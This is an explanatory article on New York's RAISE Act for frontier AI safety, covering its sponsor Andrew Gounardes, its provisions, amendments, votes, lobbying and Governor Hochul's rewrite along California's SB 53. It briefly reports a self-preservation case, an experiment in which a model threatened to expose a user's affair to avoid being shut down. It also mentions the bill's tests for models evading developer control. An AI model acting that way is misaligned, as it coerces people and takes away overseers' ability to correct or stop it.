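# Andrew Gounardes and the passage of New York's RAISE Act

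## The bill and its passage in June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, in the Assembly. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it along the lines of a California law, SB 53. In October 2026, Gounardes introduced a second bill to extend the rewritten law.

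### Gounardes before the RAISE Act

Gounardes represents District 26, in Brooklyn (New York State Senate, 2026). His earlier technology bills were about children. One would have set privacy standards for young users and ended the collection and sale of their personal data, according to a release from his office in C.A. Goldberg's *New York Child Data Privacy and Protection Act Re-introduced*. In the fall of 2023 he introduced two more, with Assemblymember Nily Rozic as the Assembly sponsor. The SAFE for Kids Act covered the algorithmic feeds that keep children scrolling, and the New York Child Data Protection Act covered the data that companies collect on them. According to background material from the New York State Senate, one reason for targeting feeds was that other states' laws restricting harmful content often ended up in court.

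Hochul and Attorney General Letitia James backed both bills, and Hochul signed them in 2024. In the New York State Senate's *Governor Hochul Signs Gounardes and Rozic's Landmark Child Internet Safety Legislation into Law*, Gounardes told the companies that "your profits are not more important than our kids' privacy and wellbeing." His campaign website credits him with defeating a million-dollar lobbying effort by "Big Tech" in the process. That is his own campaign's account, but he clearly came to AI safety with a record of fighting the industry in Albany. Hochul would also decide whether the RAISE Act became law, and the attorney general's office would enforce it.

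### Which models and companies the bill covered

New York calls each successive version of a bill a print, and legislators voted on print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Under print B, a model qualifies as a frontier model if its training, the process that adjusts its internal numbers, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer calculates this cost from average published US cloud computing prices at the start of training. It counts only the final training run and excludes failed runs, earlier experiments and salaries.

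The bill singled out the most expensive models. Before building a model, a developer knows roughly what it will spend, though nobody can be certain whether the model will help someone build a weapon, and more capable models generally cost more. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone else. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes's office stressed that the bill applied only to the largest companies and the most severe risks, and in his floor speech the same day he distinguished everyday chatbots from the most expensive systems. RAISE drew on SB 1047, a California bill with the same $100 million threshold, as the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, noted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Critics had accused it of chilling startups and academic research, and Gounardes told TechCrunch, in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled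 disasters*, that he had deliberately designed his own bill to avoid that effect.

Cost is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, most obviously because of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs. The smaller model can have similar abilities for a fraction of the money. Print B therefore also counts a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

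The bill's duties applied to any "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. One full-size frontier model already cost that much, so the total mattered only for a company that had trained nothing but distilled models. Such a company could spend $6 million on one model and not be covered until its spending on all of them passed $100 million.

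The bill exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. A buyer who acquired the full intellectual property rights in a model also took on the duties that came with it. The bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a company with its offices in California could still be covered.

### The duties

Most of the duties refer to "critical harm", which the bill defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm counts only if it results from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

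If a terrorist group used a model to help make a pathogen, the bill would attribute the harm to the developer only when three conditions were met: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the group's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and a different design or better security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The attorney general would have had to meet all three, which is a demanding test.

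Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and carry out a safety plan, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The plan had to describe safeguards against critical harm, as well as cybersecurity strong enough to hold off sophisticated attackers. It also had to detail how the developer would test for danger, including whether the model could evade its developer's control or help create another frontier model. The developer had to identify, by name or position, the senior staff responsible for compliance. It had to publish the plan, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send that version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, those officials could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to review the plan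 every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

In the bill, "deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company would therefore have needed a plan before using an unreleased model in its own business.

The bill required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." This ban was the bill's strongest provision because it could keep a finished product off the market. But the bill did not define "unreasonable" and created no licensing body to rule on a model in advance. The developer would make the first judgment, and the attorney general could then challenge it in court.

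The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), critical failure of safety controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. Unless critical harm had actually occurred, an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm, so a stolen password would not normally have qualified. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a short, plain description.

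The bill also prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the required documents, including the safety plan. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke any of these rules and ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. Fines depended on severity and were capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The bill did not give private citizens a right to sue.

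### What the June amendments removed

Press accounts differ on whether the bill as passed required developers to submit to outside audits. WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025), a public radio report from the week after the vote, described the safety plans as "subject to a third-party review". Print B contains no such requirement. In the original bill and in print A, the New York State Senate's version of June 3, subdivision 4 of the main section required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and publish the auditor's report. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected to that subdivision. In print B, subdivision 4 is the 72-hour reporting rule, and the only remaining annual review is the one that developers conduct themselves. Print B still mentions third parties in passing, for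 instance in the rule on test records, which may have caused some of the confusion.

The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would also have protected employees who reported dangers and required companies to write a plan before training their first frontier model. Like the audit, these provisions were later dropped.

| Provision | March 27 (original) | June 3 (print A) | June 9 (print B, as passed) |
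|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety plan before training a first frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum cost for a distilled model to count as a frontier model | None | None | Over $5 million |
| Human role in a model's "criminal" conduct | "Limited" | "Limited" | "No meaningful" |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

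The change from percentage caps to flat caps raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent a total of less than $200 million on computing for their frontier models, and lowered them for those that had spent more. A company that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text, and up to $10 million under the text that passed.

Print B also narrowed developers' responsibility for harms inflicted by human users. Under the earlier prints, such a harm would count against a developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Print B replaced that standard with the three-part test in the terrorist example. In Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), less than two weeks after the vote, Bores discussed how the amendments had curtailed the bill.

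### The votes

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates Bores's version of the bill to March 5, 2025. Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27 as its only sponsor. By print B he had twelve co-sponsors, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

The second amendment came on June 9, the latest date that would allow a vote on June 12. The New York State Senate's rules for 2023–24 required a bill to be available in final form for three legislative days before a vote, unless the governor certified an emergency. Open States' *S 6953*, a legislative tracker's page, shows that the remaining steps all took place on June 12. The Senate took the bill out of its technology committee, passed it and sent it to the Assembly, which substituted it for Bores's identical version and passed it too. The reported Assembly vote was 119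 to 22.

The Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1, and its stenographic record shows no debate. The clerk read the last section of the bill, number 1889 on the calendar, and immediately called the roll. Gounardes was the only senator to speak, to explain his vote. Senator Jeremy Cooney of Rochester cast the one vote against and gave no reason at the time.

City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, reported that the RAISE Act passed despite intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies. Another bill, the New York AI Act, which dealt with transparency and discrimination, passed the Senate that session but did not pass the Assembly.

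### Six months' wait for the governor

RAISE did not reach Hochul's desk until December 9, 180 days after it passed. The delay was normal. The governor's deadline starts only when a bill is delivered to her, not when both houses pass it. The Legislature can force the timing, but its leaders usually wait for the governor's office to ask for each bill, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025), and her staff often take longest over bills that are controversial or legally complicated. With 856 bills to get through in 2025, many of them from the last days of the session, a queue was probably unavoidable. The delay also gave opponents another half year to lobby. WRVO found technology companies and their trade groups already pressing Hochul for a veto within days of the vote.

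The New York State Senate's rules for 2025–26 call for a bill to be presented to the governor within thirty "calendar legislative days" of passage. However those days are counted, the rule did not force the Senate to send the RAISE Act to the governor over the summer. The 2023–24 rules, like the older ones in the New York State Senate's *Transmittal of bills to the Governor* (2014), let a sponsor ask the Senate to hold a bill back, which is useful to a sponsor who would rather keep negotiating than risk a veto.

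*Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (City & State, 2025) explains that the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after it is delivered. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter told readers in June to expect up to thirty days, a period that applies to bills still undecided when the year ends. If the governor does nothing in that time, the bill dies by pocket veto (City & State, 2024).

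Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members, and RAISE passed with enough votes in both. Gounardes still had good reason to bargain with Hochul, because New York's legislature almost never overrides a veto. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) calls an override "unheard of in Albany", even for bills that pass unanimously. Hochul vetoed 140 bills that year and negotiated changes to 88 more.

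The bargain takes the form of a chapter amendment. Formally, the governor can only sign or reject a bill, so she signs it as written, and legislators promise to pass a second bill early in the next session that changes the new law on terms already agreed. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from the government watchdog group Reinvent Albany, gives the example of a bill that cuts a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. A governor who dislikes the bill but fears bad press from a veto can sign it in exchange for a later bill that sets the limit at $12,000. Some chapter amendments fix a wrong cross-reference, while others, in the group's view, remove most of the substance of the original bill.

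The talks are private and usually involve the governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs. The original sponsors then typically carry the amendment. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the deal is informal and no court could enforce it, though the group had never heard of one failing. Until a legislator introduces the amendment, the public may get only an outline in the governor's signing memo. Most such amendments pass between January and March.

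The original text is the law until the governor signs the amendment. Print B, which the Legislature passed in June, was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, so it was due to take effect on March 19, 2026. The Legislature had those three months to replace the text before companies would have to comply with it.

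## Gounardes's arguments and the industry's objections

While the RAISE Act waited for Hochul's decision, Gounardes and his opponents argued about it in public. His case, put together from his floor speech, an op-ed and several press statements, runs like this:

1. The developers of the most powerful AI models themselves warn that the models could do grave harm.
2. No law requires these developers to have a safety plan.
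3. Competition rewards a developer that cuts corners on safety.
4. The state should therefore require a plan.

Gounardes's first premise appeals to authority. According to the Senate transcript of June 12, he told his colleagues that the warning was "not just Andrew Gounardes saying that" but came from leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies. Bores and Gounardes had already listed several such warnings in their May 2025 op-ed, *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a temporary pause in AI development. The AI company Anthropic later urged governments to regulate by April 2026 and said states might have to act if Congress was too slow.

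The third premise is that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A legal minimum for everyone removes some of that disadvantage. The op-ed said that some companies were starting to put profits ahead of safety, but named none. Bores was a little more specific in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said that companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and were now releasing models without publishing safety cards, which describe a model's risks and tests.

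Gounardes put his argument more simply for the general public in a written statement on the day of the vote: "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" Some reports place this line in his floor speech, but it isn't in the transcript. The comparison supports the idea that a dangerous product needs precautions before anyone gets hurt, but it fits his bill less well, since the federal government sets standards for seatbelts, while RAISE let each developer write its own plan.

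### How his factual claims hold up

In the floor speech, Gounardes relied on an op-ed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published in the *New York Times* the week before. Gounardes said Amodei wanted government to require a safety plan, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan." The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, a detailed news report on the op-ed, confirms only part of this. Amodei did want developers to be legally required to publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks, but he wanted the White House and Congress to impose that requirement. He advised states to keep their own laws "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and to let a federal standard replace them later. The Hill mentions no request for a shutdown plan. Gounardes may have been thinking of an experiment that Amodei described, in which a model threatened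 to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

RAISE went further than Amodei's advice to the states, because it also banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Gounardes cited Anthropic in support of regulation, but Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", according to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. Amodei later moved closer to the bill's position, arguing in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

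Gounardes also told the Senate that AI was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. His own evidence supported a weaker claim. His press release that day quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts with the "operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat" and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The May op-ed cited a finding in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel of experts, that one model's plans for biological weapons beat those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. Both findings are alarming, but they concern planning, and someone trying to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice in a laboratory. Neither the press release nor the op-ed gave any evidence on chemical weapons. Gounardes could fairly have said that AI could already help an expert plan the production of a known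 biological threat, which would have been enough to support his case for a safety plan.

Gounardes predicted in June that RAISE would be the first law in the country to require safety plans. That was reasonable at the time, but California enacted such a law in September. He also said that companies would have to write plans "for the creation of their models", but the bill's final print required a plan only before deployment.

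On July 31 Gounardes cited another industry figure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the warnings seriously. In a joint statement, the New York State Senate's *Sam Altman is Right* (2025), Gounardes and Bores replied that they were taking the warnings seriously and that Altman and others were "making the case for us." The remarks they quoted support the premise that the risk is serious, but do not endorse the RAISE Act. Weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group that opposed the act.

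### Costs for small companies

Much of the opposition was about small companies. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology industry, predicted heavy compliance burdens for startups and said that finance, advertising and medicine would struggle to adopt new AI. Alessi, head of the state's association of business incubators, said in *New York needs balance in AI* that the costs would also fall on small and medium-sized businesses that only use AI. In River Journal's *As Westchester Embraces AI, The RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, the Business Council of Westchester worried about local users such as dental offices and public relations firms.

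Gounardes and Bores answered that the bill put "no burden on any academic or startup." That is nearly right for direct duties, and a dental office with a chatbot, for example, had nothing to file. The most detailed rebuttal was *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page by the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms. The network said the $100 million threshold covered all of a company's research over its whole life, so "every startup will eventually be covered." It was right that the total was cumulative, but the final print of the bill counted only the computing for final training runs of frontier models, which most startups would never train.

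The sponsors' reply was also too sweeping. Their op-ed described companies that spend "hundreds of millions of dollars annually", but under the bill as passed, spending $100 million in total was enough for a company to be covered. As Transformer pointed out, RAISE could therefore apply to companies with no revenue. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, a startup though hardly a small business, may have been one of them.

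The bill's indirect harm to startups is a harder problem for Gounardes. The AI Alliance (2025) spoke for open-source developers, who release models for others to run and modify and cannot control how they are used. It predicted that these developers would avoid the risk by prohibiting New York companies from using their models. Local startups would then have to pay for a model they could have had for free, or use an older one. Exempting startups from the bill's duties does not prevent this, and Gounardes did not address it in his 2025 statements.

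The AI Alliance also called computing power a "bad proxy for actual risk", because smaller and more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. Gounardes did not answer this objection either. It is an awkward argument for an opponent to make, because if small models are becoming dangerous, the state has a reason to regulate more companies.

### Misuse by others and "unreasonable risk"

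Opponents also drew comparisons to cars. In *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, a letter to Hochul from a trade association of internet companies, Hedger (2025) argued that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. The R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which had nine signatories, compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every road accident. CCIA (2025), another technology trade association, objected to punishing developers for uses that they "can't predict or control."

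Courts do hold carmakers responsible for defective designs, however, and the standard in the bill's final print was closer to that. The R Street letter dates from May 12, before legislators narrowed the standard to foreseeable and preventable harms. Five days after the vote, Hedger still complained of liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses", which the narrower standard would have excluded. Gounardes gave no detailed public answer to the liability objection, but the amendment partly addressed it.

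The complaint about vague terms is stronger. Before each release, a developer would have had to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable" and whether its safeguards would "appropriately reduce" it. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, noted that the bill supplied no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, and said this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". Its commentary is right about the missing definition but overstates the attorney general's power, because a court would have made the final decision. It also has other mistakes, including a critical harm threshold of 100 million people instead of 100. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", as with many laws. AI developers had nothing comparable to the decades of court decisions that show companies in older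 fields, such as car safety, what the word means.

In the op-ed, Bores and Gounardes defended the bill's flexibility. They wrote that it avoided "hyper-specific rules" and a new regulator, and held companies "to their own commitments". This is a good defense of letting companies write their own safety plans, but it doesn't cover the deployment ban, which a company could violate even if it fully followed its own plan.

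Hedger also raised a constitutional objection that Gounardes did not answer. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states found that California compelled speech when it required businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. Hedger argued that requiring a developer to describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm raised the same First Amendment problem. That court's decisions do not bind judges in New York, who might also see test procedures as facts rather than opinions, though a safety plan would probably contain both.

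### Whether companies could comply

Opponents said the bill was unworkable and would drive developers out of New York. Gounardes's main reply came on August 21, after several AI companies signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules on transparency, copyright and safety. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), he and Bores said the signatures showed that the claim of impossibility "was always a lie."

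The signatures are decent evidence that large developers can write and follow safety plans, whatever their reasons for signing, but little evidence of whether they could apply New York's ban on "unreasonable" risk. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted about 26 initial signatories and noted that the companies still had to meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says developers can rely on the code's safety chapter to meet those duties. Its list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company might sign because it finds the code easy to follow, or because signing is the least troublesome way to obey a law it dislikes.

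The European duties, which began to apply on August 2, also weakened his second premise. New York still had no such requirement, but the largest developers now had legal obligations on severe risks if they offered their models in Europe.

He made a similar argument when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. In the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), he and Bores called safeguards on advanced AI "both necessary and possible." The signing showed that such a law could win approval from a governor who had vetoed an earlier one. But nobody had yet had to comply with SB 53, and Transformer listed the ban on release among the ways RAISE went further.

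Bores had the better reply to the objection about companies leaving the state. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules, which require companies to run and document security programs and report breaches, and wrote that Wall Street did not move to Delaware.

### State rules and Congress

NetChoice and the American Innovators Network warned of a "patchwork" of state laws. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would mean fifty compliance programs, or one program built around the strictest state. The R Street Institute letter added that New York would in effect regulate developers nationwide, including some with no direct business ties to the state. Gounardes did not address this last point.

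Bores conceded the general objection. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he agreed that the patchwork of state laws was a real problem and said that fifty different rules forever would be "not good". He saw state laws as trials that Congress could later borrow from, and noted that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. Gounardes also blamed Congress, which he told Transformer "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag these days."

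In May 2025, congressional Republicans proposed preempting state AI laws without setting a federal standard to replace them. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025) quotes the text, which would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, a joint statement with Bores, Gounardes (2025) said, "This is not innovation; it's abdication," and argued that nobody could declare a changing technology safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade.

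The House narrowly passed the ban on May 22 as part of a budget bill, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The US Senate had rejected it by July 1, according to a statement from the advocacy group Accountable Tech. Amodei had also opposed it in his op-ed, calling ten years "far too blunt an instrument". His company, Anthropic, took roughly Gounardes's position on timing when it endorsed SB 53 that September, while saying that it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork (Anthropic, 2025).

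The charge of "abdication" is a strong answer to a ban on state laws that puts no federal rules in their place. It is a weaker answer to NetChoice, which asked Hochul to support a single federal approach. Their dispute is over how long to wait for one, and events have so far favored Gounardes. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report updated in July 2026, found that federal AI legislation was still stalled.

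In his September statement, Gounardes added that California and New York could together create a "de facto national standard". That would work if the two laws matched, but RAISE as passed differed from SB 53 in its thresholds and its deployment ban, so keeping more of his own bill weakened this reply.

### Lobbying and advertising

The American Innovators Network, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, led the most visible campaign against the bill. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the network planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. By early October, Transformer had found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and over $100,000 in digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Google had shown the network's ads on RAISE more than six million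 times. Some Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

Y Combinator, which invests in startups, also backed the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like RAISE. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying so intense since social media companies fought his children's bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), his office put the total at "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The American Innovators Network's recorded spending comes to a few hundred thousand dollars, so most of those millions would have to have come from other companies.

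In the July statement on Altman, Gounardes and Bores accused the bill's opponents of running a "disinformation campaign". The network's page did misstate how the bill counted costs. But the complaints about vague terms and conflicting state laws were ordinary policy arguments, and Bores had accepted one of them.

Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. That fall, Bores entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and the group made him its first target. In an early ad, it said that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as WYSU reported.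 The group had spent $1.1 million against him by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and about $8 million by the end of the race. Groups favoring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him.

Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result is weak evidence of opposition to the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. By then Leading the Future had accepted the amended law, according to Newsday (2026). Its ads make more sense as a warning to other politicians than as an attempt to undo the act.

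Polling suggested that the public supported Gounardes's bill. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported a survey by his own firm, Beacon Research, in which 84% of New Yorkers supported RAISE and 8% opposed it. But Shelter described the bill by the disasters it was meant to prevent, such as power grid failures, and few people would oppose it on that description. AI also mattered less to voters than the margin suggests, ranking 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites. Among experts, the bill's best-known supporter was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

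### What evidence could settle

Gounardes presented plenty of evidence that AI might be dangerous but very little that a mandatory safety plan would make it safer. The R Street Institute letter made this objection in May, and he never really answered it. He said that the bill wrote into law what responsible companies had already promised. The American Innovators Network said that it duplicated what many developers already did. If both are right, most of the benefit would come from developers that break such promises or never make them, and the added burden on the others should be modest. That is hard to reconcile with the network's talk of crushing burdens. The most useful evidence would show which companies skip tests or publish nothing in the absence of a legal requirement, and whether they change once there is one.

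The deployment ban also raises the question of whether anyone can judge "unreasonable risk" before a model is in use. If independent testers examined the same unreleased model and mostly agreed on how dangerous it was, the ban would look enforceable, but wide disagreement would make NetChoice's complaint about legal uncertainty hard to dismiss.

The predictions about business are the easiest to check. The AI Alliance expected developers to withhold open models from New York, and Tech:NYC expected local industries to fall behind. Either would show up in license terms and company announcements once a law took effect, though a law without the deployment ban would only partly test their predictions.

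## The governor's rewrite and the December 2025 agreement

According to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, Hochul asked for the RAISE Act on Monday, December 8, and received it the next day. She sent legislators a "redline", or marked-up copy, that same Tuesday. It replaced the bill's entire text with wording from SB 53, the California law that Newsom had signed in September.

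Issie Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer, citing two people who had reviewed the redline. City & State then obtained a draft. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy its reporter viewed on December 11, also describes a close match with California's law.

### The law she copied

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

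Most of the duties fall on the large developers. Each must publish and follow a safety plan describing how it "approaches" ten topics, such as how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous and what it does about risks from models it uses in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any in-house risk assessments.

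Developers of both classes must publish basic facts about each new model and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

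Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it releases a model whose risk exceeds a limit set in its own published plan. This is weaker than a ban on releasing dangerous models, which SB 53 does not contain, because the developer writes the plan and doesn't have to set a limit.

### Hochul's case for the rewrite

Hochul mainly argued for a common standard. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that when she signed the bill, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, expanded on the argument in a report carried by the broadcaster WSKG. She said every major technology company is in both states, so matching laws would amount to "a de facto national standard".

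The sponsors did not dispute the prediction, but they worried that the standard would become hard to change. They wanted California's law to be a minimum, and two large states with the same text would make it harder for anyone to go further. SB 53 gives their position some support, since its findings say that California may need more legislation if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

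Copying SB 53 would also have changed little in practice. The largest developers already had to comply with it in California, so a New York version would mainly have given a second attorney general the power to sue them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

Hochul gave another reason in the approval message that accompanied her signature. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her as writing that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair complaint about the deployment ban, which never defined "unreasonable" risk, but Hochul deleted the ban instead of proposing a definition. Her replacement gives more detail about what a safety plan must discuss. It is still no more specific about how safe a model must be, because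 each developer sets its own thresholds.

The message described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications", though they replaced the whole bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a longer passage, which includes a change that would have let a developer say in an incident report that it knew little about a model an outsider had modified. The amended law has no such provision.

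### Trump's executive order

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, two days after the redline. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine explained. It did not cancel any state law by itself. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it also restricted federal funding, such as broadband grants, for states that did not conform to a proposed national framework.

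Hochul told reporters on December 8 that it would be "devastating" if Washington took away states' ability to protect their citizens, though WSKG reported that she acknowledged Trump's order was now part of her decision. She sent the redline before Trump signed the order, so the order can't fully explain it, but he had announced that week that he would sign.

Matching California's law gave New York limited legal protection. It weakened the argument that state laws form a burdensome patchwork, but not the argument that they compel speech, since both states require developers to publish safety plans.

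### The fundraisers

Hochul's critics thought the industry had swayed her. David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months and backed Leading the Future, the super PAC then attacking Bores. The San Francisco Public Press, citing *The New York Times*, added that Hochul had traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Samuels.

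The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in Manhattan on October 3 that brought in nearly $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill so that she could collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions."

The case against Hochul rests on timing and on how closely her draft matched what the industry wanted. This evidence is suggestive, but a governor who sincerely wanted one standard for New York and California would have sent the same draft. Lapowsky's sources said her draft also went further than Tech:NYC had asked. They said the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. One source suggested instead that the super PAC had "scared her", but called this a gut reaction.

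### From stalemate to signature

Legislators received the redline as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. City & State's three sources said that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53, and that a veto looked likely if Hochul would not compromise. Neither sponsor would discuss the talks. Gounardes kept making his public case for the bill, which he compared to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini". Bores defended the deployment ban to WSKG by citing tobacco companies, which knew before anyone else that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, organized dozens of parents to urge Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes.

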